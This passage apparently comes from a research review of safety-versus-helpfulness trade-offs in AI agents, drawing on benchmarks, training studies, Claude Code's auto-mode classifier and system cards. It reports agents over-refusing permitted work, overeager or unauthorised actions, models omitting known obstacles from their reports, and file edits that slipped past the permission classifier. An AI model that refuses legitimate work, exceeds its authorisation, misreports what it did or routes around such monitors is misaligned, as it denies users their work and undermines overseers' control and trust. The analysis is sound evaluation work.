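| GPT-5 | 1.78 → 2.11 | 1.96 → 1.91 | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 → 0.41 | 0.78 → 0.81 | 0% |

The average helpfulness loss of 0.03 understates how much quitting reduces helpfulness, because it includes models that hardly ever quit. Five of the six open models quit in fewer than 9% of runs, and all five scored slightly higher on helpfulness. The six proprietary models lost about 0.10 in helpfulness on average and gained 0.64 in safety. GPT-4o lost 27% of its helpfulness.

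Claude 4 Sonnet quit in nearly three-quarters of its runs but lost almost no helpfulness. Bonagiri and colleagues suggest that agents mostly quit tasks they would have failed or handled wrongly anyway. The baseline scores support this, since a helpfulness score of 1 means the agent had only a small chance of achieving what the user wanted. But agents with such low scores had little helpfulness to lose, and a model that completes most of its tasks could lose much more by quitting.

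ToolEmu can't show whether the specified prompt causes premature stops on ordinary work. All of its tasks are ambiguous and risky, so many quits may have been justified, and it has no matching tasks on which quitting would clearly be wrong. In the finance department, "quit if you need more information" could apply to every invoice with a missing detail. There is some reason to worry, since GPT-4 declared more than half of WebArena's feasible tasks impossible when its prompt told it to stop on impossible ones. To test this, an evaluator could fill in the missing details, for instance by leaving only one address in the note, and run all three prompts again.

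### Rules that a model writes for itself

*LCO* (Wan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes another method tested on ToolEmu, in which the model first writes its own list of three to five safety rules for the task. The model then proposes several candidate actions, combines the best ones and alters the worst, and GPT-4o chooses the candidate that best balances safety and effectiveness. If every candidate breaks a rule, the run halts.

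The averages below cover four models. Self Defense is a method designed to protect models against malicious prompts, and Goal Priority is an instruction to put safety ahead of the task.

| Method | Runs with unsafe behaviour | Helpfulness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.1% | 6.68 |
| Self Defense | 10.8% | 4.37 |
| Goal Priority | 13.8% | 7.79 |
| LCO | 6.1% | 6.74 |

On average, LCO made agents much safer without making them less helpful, although GPT-4's helpfulness fell from 7.57 to 7.28. Goal Priority made all four models more helpful than LCO did, and it made GPT-3.5 equally safe, so LCO had no advantage for that model. An instruction can therefore improve both safety and helpfulness on this test, although added instructions did little for most of the models on Guardian Agent Bench.

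Small differences in these rates are unreliable. Wan and colleagues report an unsafe rate for LCO with GPT-3.5 of 6.99% in their main results and 2.08% in a later comparison, a difference of about seven runs. The helpfulness scores are also weak evidence about ordinary work because they come from ToolEmu. If the model writes a rule that is too strict, such as "never use an override", LCO could halt a permitted payment without this test recording the loss.

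### Examples of refusal and ordinary work

Sun, Liu and Weng (2026), in *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents*, did test ordinary tasks. They filled the conversation with up to 20 harmful requests, each followed by a short refusal, and then gave the agent a new task. After 20 such examples, seven open models acted safely on 90% to 99% of harmful requests. They also refused more regular tasks:

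| Model | Regular tasks refused, no examples | Regular tasks refused, 20 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.0% | 14.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.6% | 12.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.0% | 6.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0% | 5.9% |
| Gemma4-4B | 15.7% | 20.8% |
| Gemma4-26B | 0.8% | 1.8% |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.0% | 0.8% |

Only the last two models barely changed. Qwen3-30B seems to have avoided the drawback, but the benefit didn't carry over to AgentHarm, where its rate of safe behaviour on harmful tasks fell from 63% to 22% after the same examples.

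Increased refusals probably explain only part of the drop in tool-use scores. On BFCL Multi-Turn, where each task requires several tool calls in a row, Qwen3.5-9B's score fell by 13 points, nearly twice the rise in its refusal rate. Llama-3.1-8B lost 20 points on API-Bank, another tool-use test. The refusal rates come from different tasks, though, so they aren't strictly comparable with these scores.

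#### Starting with ordinary tasks

Sun and colleagues raised safety with less effect on task performance by having the agent complete up to 20 ordinary tasks before the harmful request arrived. Safe behaviour rose by 9 to 52 points, depending on the model, and average scores on BFCL and API-Bank changed by less than a point. They recommend five to ten such tasks at the start of each session.

On average, safety improved with almost no loss in task completion, but some models lost about 3 points. BFCL has only 200 tasks, so a 3-point loss is six tasks and could be chance or a real effect. The safety gain was smaller, averaging 8 points, on a benchmark with less openly harmful requests. The tests mostly use harmful requests, so they don't show whether the agent would follow a rule, such as one requiring two signatures, when it blocks a legitimate goal.

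In a variation on this method, Sun and colleagues replaced the agent's work on the ordinary tasks with short agreeable replies such as "Sure, I can help." Llama-3.1-8B's safe behaviour on AgentHarm still rose from 35% to 91%, but its API-Bank score fell from 79% to 50%. The researchers think the model learned from the conversation that it could answer in plain text instead of calling tools. An agent that stops calling tools can't misuse them, so part of the safety gain may come from lost ability rather than caution.

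In the same paper, a standing instruction to refuse harmful requests raised safe behaviour at the start of a session by 7 to 37 points, but the paper reports no completion scores for it.

### Training that rewards safe help

Training can produce much larger losses. Sun and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on AgentAlign, a dataset of 18,749 examples that combines refusals of harmful requests with normal tool use. The model's rate of safe behaviour on their own benchmark rose from 44.1% to 91.4%, but its scores on two tool-use benchmarks fell, from 64% to 17% on BFCL and from 85.6% to 64.8% on API-Bank.

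Sun and colleagues say the original AgentAlign paper reported little loss of usefulness. Their own result isn't quite a failed replication, because they used harder tests than that paper, which measured usefulness on AgentHarm's harmless tasks. Small losses at each step add up, so long tasks can reveal a loss of usefulness that doesn't show up in short ones.

Sun and colleagues blame excessive caution, but they retrained all of a small model's parameters, which may also have damaged its general ability to use tools. Counting the failed BFCL runs that ended in a refusal or without a tool call would help separate the two causes.

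The reward used in training also affects how often an agent refuses. *SafeSearch* (Zhan, Budiman-Chan et al., 2025) trained agents that search for information before answering. They learned by trial and error, with rewards for correct answers to ordinary questions. On harmful requests, an unsafe answer lost the agent 1.5 points, while a safe one earned between 1 point, for a bare refusal, and 4 points, depending on how helpful it was. The agents also received small rewards for safe search queries and penalties for unsafe ones.

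In a comparison version, every safe answer earned 4 points, so a bare refusal was worth as much as a useful answer. The results are for a model with 7 billion parameters:

| Training | Harmful answers to harmful requests | Correct answers to trivia questions | Refusals of harmless but risky-looking requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 32.4% | 54.9% | 1.0% |
| SafeSearch | 2.2% | 54.9% | 12.1% |
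| SafeSearch without the helpfulness reward | 2.6% | 54.5% | 27.3% |

Removing the helpfulness reward more than doubled refusals without making the agent safer on these harmful requests, so the extra refusals were unnecessary. Even with that reward, SafeSearch refused about 12 times as many harmless requests as the agent trained only on correct answers. The trivia scores don't reflect these refusals because trivia questions seldom look dangerous. The refusal figures come from 300 OR-Bench prompts, and Zhan and colleagues note that some replies counted as refusals offered a safe alternative.

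The safety gain is probably smaller than it first appears. The model that judged these results also supplied the training rewards, so the agent may have learned to satisfy that judge. When Claude Sonnet 4 judged the same kinds of answers, SafeSearch's harmful rate was 7.2% rather than 2.2%. Across three sets of harmful requests, the harmful rate fell by 79% to 85% according to Sonnet 4, compared with over 90% according to the original judge. The agents also made at most three searches per question, so the study provides little evidence about persistence on long tasks.

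### Rewriting the agent's reasoning

Yang and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model to correct both over-refusals and violations. Before each action, the agent writes a short piece of reasoning, which the model edits. The model also receives the request, the names of the tools, and the earlier reasoning and results. The agent, which is otherwise unchanged, then chooses its action based on the edited reasoning.

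The training examples teach the module to respond in three ways:

- If the reasoning is safe and useful, the module leaves it alone.
- If it would lead to a forbidden action, the module makes a small change that blocks or redirects the action.
- If it mistakes permitted work for forbidden work, the module changes it so that the agent resumes the task.

For example, if the finance agent wrote that it must not re-send a returned payment because overrides are forbidden, the module should direct it back to the permitted payment.

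They tested the module on AgentBoundary with ten combinations of model and harness:

| Configuration | Risky-looking permitted tasks completed | Routine-looking forbidden tasks handled safely | Safety over all four task versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 28.7% → 57.8% | 99.5% → 99.5% | 99.4% → 95.5% |
| GPT-5.5 in OpenClaw | 36.6% → 50.3% | 99.5% → 98.8% | 99.2% → 99.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36.6% → 58.9% | 91.2% → 95.9% | 93.1% → 96.3% |
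| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 45.0% → 63.0% | 82.2% → 97.0% | 93.2% → 97.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 58.7% → 68.4% | 99.5% → 99.3% | 99.4% → 99.4% |
| GLM-5 | 36.8% → 52.6% | 91.7% → 97.0% | 96.4% → 98.1% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 37.1% → 60.7% | 97.4% → 98.8% | 98.2% → 97.8% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 23.7% → 55.6% | 87.2% → 97.0% | 95.3% → 97.5% |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B | 38.5% → 50.8% | 83.5% → 94.1% | 90.6% → 94.5% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 4.6% → 10.6% | 78.7% → 87.1% | 73.4% → 80.4% |

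With the module, completion of the risky-looking permitted tasks rose by an average of 18.2 points, and safety on the routine-looking forbidden tasks rose by an average of 5.4. Completion rose in all ten configurations. Safety rose in seven, stayed the same for GPT-5.5 by itself, and fell in the other two by 0.2 and 0.7 points, which is small enough to be chance. In eight configurations, then, the agent with the module completed more of the permitted tasks and was no less safe on the forbidden ones.

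#### How much came from the training

Adding any second model to the agent might change its behaviour, so Yang and colleagues also tested the untrained module. They compared the module with GuardAgent, a guard that writes code to check each action, and with Thought-Aligner, an earlier module that edits reasoning but was built mainly for safety. Each cell gives completion of permitted tasks that look risky, then safety on forbidden tasks that look routine.

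| Addition | GPT-5.5 | Average of four models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.7% / 99.5% | 31.9% / 90.4% |
| Untrained module | 46.7% / 87.6% | 46.0% / 87.5% |
| Thought-Aligner | 32.6% / 99.7% | 41.7% / 93.6% |
| GuardAgent | 18.2% / 99.9% | 26.9% / 96.3% |
| Trained module | 57.8% / 99.5% | 55.8% / 96.6% |

For GPT-5.5, the untrained module raised completion by 18 points but lowered safety by 12. Training the module raised completion by another 11 points and restored the lost safety. Most of the gain in completion therefore came from having another model rewrite the reasoning, even without training.

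GuardAgent had the opposite effect, raising GPT-5.5's safety by 0.4 points and lowering completion by 10.5. A guard that only blocks actions can't help when an agent has already decided to refuse, because there is no action to check. Editing the agent's reasoning can lead it to attempt the task instead.

Thought-Aligner also improved both scores for three of the four models, including GPT-5.5. Training a module to correct both kinds of error may therefore not be necessary to improve both scores, although the module trained that way raised completion more than twice as much on average. Thought-Aligner is half the size of that module, which could explain part of the difference.

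#### Does the joint gain hold up?

GPT-5.5's overall safety score is the main evidence against a joint gain. It fell by 3.9 points even though safety on the routine-looking forbidden tasks didn't change, so the loss must have come from the other three versions. Yang and colleagues don't break the loss down. With about 1,000 tasks per version, it amounts to roughly 156 more unsafe runs. If all of these were on openly harmful tasks, GPT-5.5's safety on those tasks would have fallen by about 16 points, a serious failure. If they were on permitted tasks, the judge may have rated as risky some actions that GPT-5.5 had previously refused to take.

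The problem may be limited to GPT-5.5 outside OpenClaw. By the same calculation, no other configuration lost more than about 3 points in total across those three versions. With OpenClaw as its harness, GPT-5.5's completion of the permitted tasks that look risky rose by 13.7 points, and its overall safety stayed the same.

They also don't report completion of the plainly harmless tasks, which would show whether the module interferes with ordinary work. The pooled scores suggest no large loss. With the risky-looking permitted tasks subtracted, combined performance on the other three versions rose in nine configurations and fell by less than 2 points in total for Qwen3.8-27B. But these totals include refusals of forbidden tasks, so better refusals could hide some loss of ordinary work.

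The training tasks may also have given the module an advantage. They were separate from the test tasks, but the researchers built both by rewording harmless requests to sound alarming and harmful ones to sound routine. The module could have learned to recognise these styles of writing as well as the facts that determine permission. Such a shortcut might fail on openly harmful tasks, which also sound alarming. GPT-5.5's lower overall safety would fit that explanation, but the results for most other configurations don't.

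Some of the increase in task completion may not come from better judgment about what the agent is permitted to do. SmolLM3-3B's score for handling all tasks well rose from 2.6% to 14.1%, perhaps because a model nearly five times its size was assisting its reasoning. In the school bulletin task, where permission was unclear, DeepSeek V4 Flash refused without the module but published the bulletin with it, and the benchmark counts publishing as a success.

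BLINDSPOT's safe twins and their hostile counterparts would be a more independent test of the module, because other researchers wrote them in ordinary office language. An evaluator could run the module on both without retraining it, and add long legitimate tasks to check whether editing every step makes the agent lose track of its work.

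## Costs in deployed agents

A benchmark gives an agent a fixed set of tasks, usually in short, fresh sessions. In a company, most tasks involve no conflict with a constraint, and a session can last for hours. People also approve actions, interrupt runs and switch off protections that annoy them. The most detailed public figures on how a guard performs under these conditions are for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and most come from Anthropic.

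Claude Code used to ask users for approval before running commands or changing files, unless they turned the prompts off. Auto mode replaces most of those prompts with a guard. Anthropic began making auto mode the default in August 2026. By 12 November, interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

### Two-stage checking

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains which actions the guard checks. Tools that can't change anything, such as file searches, run without a check. So do edits inside the project folder, since the user can review them through version control. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to a classifier, a language model that works in up to two stages:

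1. A fast filter answers yes or no, with an instruction to block when in doubt.
2. If the filter flags the action, the model considers the same material again, this time reasoning step by step, and makes the final decision.

| | False blocks (10,000 real tool calls) | Misses (52 real overeager actions) | Misses (1,000 synthetic data leaks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
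| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

An overeager action goes beyond what the user authorised in order to get the task done. The reasoning stage can only clear actions the filter has flagged, so it can reduce false blocks but can't catch overeager actions the filter missed. Under the bell-curve assumption, d′ rises from about 2.9 to 3.6, which suggests that reasoning makes the classifier better at telling overeager actions from authorised ones, as well as more lenient.

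The 17% is 9 of 52 actions, with a 95% interval of roughly 9% to 30%. The sample contains only actions that an employee denied or that were flagged afterwards, so it leaves out any that nobody noticed. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had consented to. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a pull request (a proposed code change) hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

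The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' results. Anthropic also tried giving it only the tool calls. That version missed the fewest overeager actions, but it blocked things the user had plainly asked for.

### False blocks over a long run

A false-block rate of 0.4% per call sounds negligible, but a long run gives it many chances to matter. If errors are independent, the chance of at least one false block in 200 permitted calls is

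1 − (1 − 0.004)²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.55

so about 55% of such runs would have one. The average would be 0.8 false blocks per run, compared with 17 if the fast filter worked alone. If Anthropic's sample left out calls that skip the classifier, only the checked calls in a run should count towards the 200.

Fewer than 55% of runs would lose permitted work, because a blocked agent is told why and can try another route. Anthropic says a false block usually means a single retry, but it doesn't report completion rates with and without the guard, so the actual amount of lost work is unknown.

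Errors are also unlikely to be independent, because a blocked agent may try something similar next. Suppose the overall rate stays at 0.4%, but each false block has a 30% chance of being followed immediately by another. False blocks would affect only about 43% of 200-call runs, but about 5% of runs would have three in a row. If errors were independent, about one run in 80,000 would.

In auto mode, Claude Code stops the agent after 3 consecutive denials or 20 in total. In an interactive session, it then asks the user how to proceed, but in an unattended run it ends the process because there is nobody to ask. If a finance agent were re-sending returned payments overnight, three mistaken denials in a row could leave all the remaining payments unsent. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* says unattended runs still start in manual mode, so this risk applies only where someone has turned on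 auto mode for them.

The limit of 20 doesn't grow with the length of the run. At a false-block rate of 0.4% per call, an agent would reach 20 false blocks after about 5,000 checked calls on average, even if it recovered from every one. A very long run could therefore hit the limit and end without the agent attempting anything forbidden.

Figures from one customer suggest that denials are less widespread than the 55% might imply. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article published by Anthropic, reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a software company, included a denial. If the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of calls and its errors were independent, mistaken denials alone would produce that figure in sessions of only about 26 checked calls. Gusto's sessions may therefore be short, its errors may cluster, or its false-block rate may be lower. Vorwerck takes the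 10% as evidence that the classifier is useful without slowing legitimate work, but a count of denials can't show how many were correct. If one call in a thousand were dangerous, about five in six blocks would be mistaken at Anthropic's rates.

### Human approval as the baseline

The downsides of a guard depend partly on what it replaces. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares auto mode with people approving each action. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. Once in each session, the text of a permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran.

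| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the commands, and auto mode caught 89%. The share that testers blocked fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, a decline that short tests would miss. Auto mode's rate stayed the same.

The difference is far too large to be due to chance, but the testers worked in an artificial environment with nothing of their own at risk. Developers protecting their own systems might be more careful. Anthropic acknowledged in an earlier article that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who already reviews every action carefully. The study also tested only dangerous commands, so it doesn't compare how often people and auto mode reject permitted ones.

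Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. A model judged that 6.3% of the manually approved sessions contained a seriously harmful action the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. Some of this gap may arise because people use the two modes for different work. Vorwerck describes a Gusto engineer who leaves auto mode and checks each call by hand when he works on production infrastructure, where mistakes do the most damage. If others do the same, manual sessions would contain more serious harm even if people reviewed actions as well as the classifier does.

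We can't tell from either comparison whether the August version of auto mode still has a 0.4% false-block rate. Anthropic had strengthened the classifier after Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, attacked it with synthetic examples. The miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%, but Anthropic doesn't report how the change affected false blocks.

#### When people switch protections off

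Many users had stopped reviewing each action. Anthropic reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts and started a quarter of interactive sessions with the prompts bypassed. Among command-line users, 43% had rules that automatically approved any use of a programming-language interpreter, which in practice allows almost any command.

A stricter guard can prevent fewer violations than a looser one if it annoys users enough that they switch it off. Suppose a guard catches 95% of dangerous actions while it is on, but users switch it off in a quarter of sessions. If dangerous actions are equally common in all sessions, it catches about 71% overall. A guard that catches 83% and stays on would do better, but a benchmark that keeps both guards on would rank the stricter one higher.

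Users can also change how strict a guard is. Vorwerck reports that an engineering manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. His agent therefore has a different operating point from the one Anthropic measured and probably stops for him more often.

### The cost of interruptions

An agent can spend much longer waiting for an answer than the user spends reading the prompt. Suppose an agent asks for approval 50 times in a run. At ten seconds per prompt, the user spends about eight minutes reading. If the user also takes five minutes to notice each prompt, the agent is idle for more than four hours.

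Vorwerck claims that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions with auto mode than it did under the previous default. This is Anthropic's own figure, and the article doesn't give the underlying times or define an interruption. Replacing prompts with a guard almost guarantees some increase. The figure shows that people have to step in less often, but not that the agent uses the extra time productively.

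Anthropic found that, among business customers who had adopted auto mode, developers who used it shipped about 25% more pull requests. Fewer interruptions could explain this, or more productive developers may have been more likely to choose auto mode. Vorwerck also describes an agent at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, that ran from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and produced three pull requests. Randomly assigning similar tasks to auto mode or manual approval, then counting the finished and accepted work, would give a better estimate of auto mode's effect on output.

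### An independent stress test

Auto mode did much worse in an outside test. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that it let through 81.0% of unauthorised actions (95% interval 73.8% to 87.4%). It also blocked 19.8% of permitted actions, according to Machine Heart's summary of the paper, *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*

The test used 128 prompts based on four tasks: cleaning up code branches, cancelling jobs, restarting services and deleting old files. In each prompt, the user's aim was clear, but the request could leave open which items it covered, how far the effects could spread or how risky the action was. The environments contained authorised targets next to unauthorised ones, so the agent could easily exceed its authorisation.

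Combining the counts and rates from the two sources shows where the errors came from:

| Actions | Unauthorised, blocked | Unauthorised, let through | Permitted, blocked | Permitted, let through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checked by the classifier | 27 | 64 | 22 | 47 |
| File edits that skip the classifier | 0 | 51 | 0 | 42 |
| Total | 27 | 115 | 22 | 89 |

Nearly half of the unauthorised actions that the classifier missed were file edits it never checked. When the expected command-line tool was missing, agents often edited the files that recorded the system's state, which had the same effect as using the tool. Extending the classifier to those edits might not help much, though, because it missed 70.3% of the unauthorised actions it did check. It also blocked 31.9% of the permitted ones.

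Ji and colleagues attribute the gap between their 81.0% and Anthropic's 17% to a different workload. In their test, 56% of the actions were unauthorised, which is presumably far more than in ordinary coding. A higher share of unauthorised actions doesn't by itself change either error rate, but these cases were also harder because they depended on exactly what the user had authorised, which is where Anthropic found most of its own classifier's misses. The 19.8% is also a poor estimate of false blocks in everyday use, where most permitted calls aren't close to the limit of what the user authorised.

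The classifier seems to respond partly to how risky an action looks, as many agents do on AgentBoundary. The test reveals this weakness, which ordinary traffic could hide. The classifier blocked 9.2% of permitted actions when the prompt described a low-risk development setting and 34.8% when it described a high-impact shared one. It missed 94.4% of unauthorised actions when the request concerned a single object and 77.6% when it covered the broadest group. Anthropic has made changes since the test in April 2026, so the current version may do better.

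### What system cards report

Comparing two models' trade-offs requires rates of both overeager action and excessive caution on matched tasks. In their headline claims, Anthropic and OpenAI mostly report only one of the two.

In its June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic states that the underlying model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. The summary of its card for Claude Opus 4.8 discusses such actions under alignment and mentions over-elaborate refusals in a different part. Anthropic claims that the safeguards of Fable 5.2, released in November, are as robust as those of Fable 5.1 and cause fewer unnecessary blocks (Goel, *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with faster AI capabilities*). But this claim concerns cybersecurity and biology safeguards, so it doesn't show whether the agent exceeds its authority less often or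 gives up less easily.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has separate sections on whether the model respects warnings and whether it respects auto-review, a mode in OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, that is similar in purpose to auto mode. No heading in its alignment chapter mentions premature stops or over-refusal. In its launch announcement, OpenAI reports that Astra produced unintended outcomes 89% less often than GPT-5.6 Sol on an internal test of difficult business scenarios. This figure covers only one side of the trade-off, so interpreting it requires a completion rate from the same scenarios.

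The card also covers a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, which is closer to the mix of tasks in deployment than a set of deliberately difficult cases. To complete the comparison, the same tasks would also need to be scored for completed work and unnecessary stops.

In the GPT-6.2 card, published on 17 November, OpenAI says that its two new models performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work (quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). Such omissions make it harder to check whether an agent was justified in stopping.

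### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October, after internal tests. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had not met the company's bar for staying within its scope and authorisation, or for telling users what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). It sometimes carried on without asking for permission, or used outside tools when doing so could be unsafe.

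The same model had improved on what OpenAI calls "model laziness", which Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* describes as stopping before a task is fully complete. It was apparently more persistent but kept less reliably to its limits, and the gain in persistence wasn't enough for OpenAI to release it. The decision resembles applying a violation limit, as in constrained reinforcement learning.

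Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* presents the decision as a choice between persistence and safe behaviour. Jain did say that safety and alignment involve a trade-off, but the case is weak evidence that greater persistence required less safe behaviour. Two versions of a model can differ in many ways, and the press accounts give no rates for either the improvement or the decline. Without them, we can't calculate how much adherence fell for each additional task completed, or tell whether the same change in training caused both.

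OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra less than two months later. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI intends the model to be its most capable for complex professional projects. Since it performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, OpenAI may have made it more capable without a general loss of adherence. But it was more likely to omit known obstacles, which is a decline in honest reporting, one of the two areas where GPT-6.1 had fallen short. OpenAI evidently didn't require the new model to match GPT-6 Astra on every measure of reporting before releasing it.
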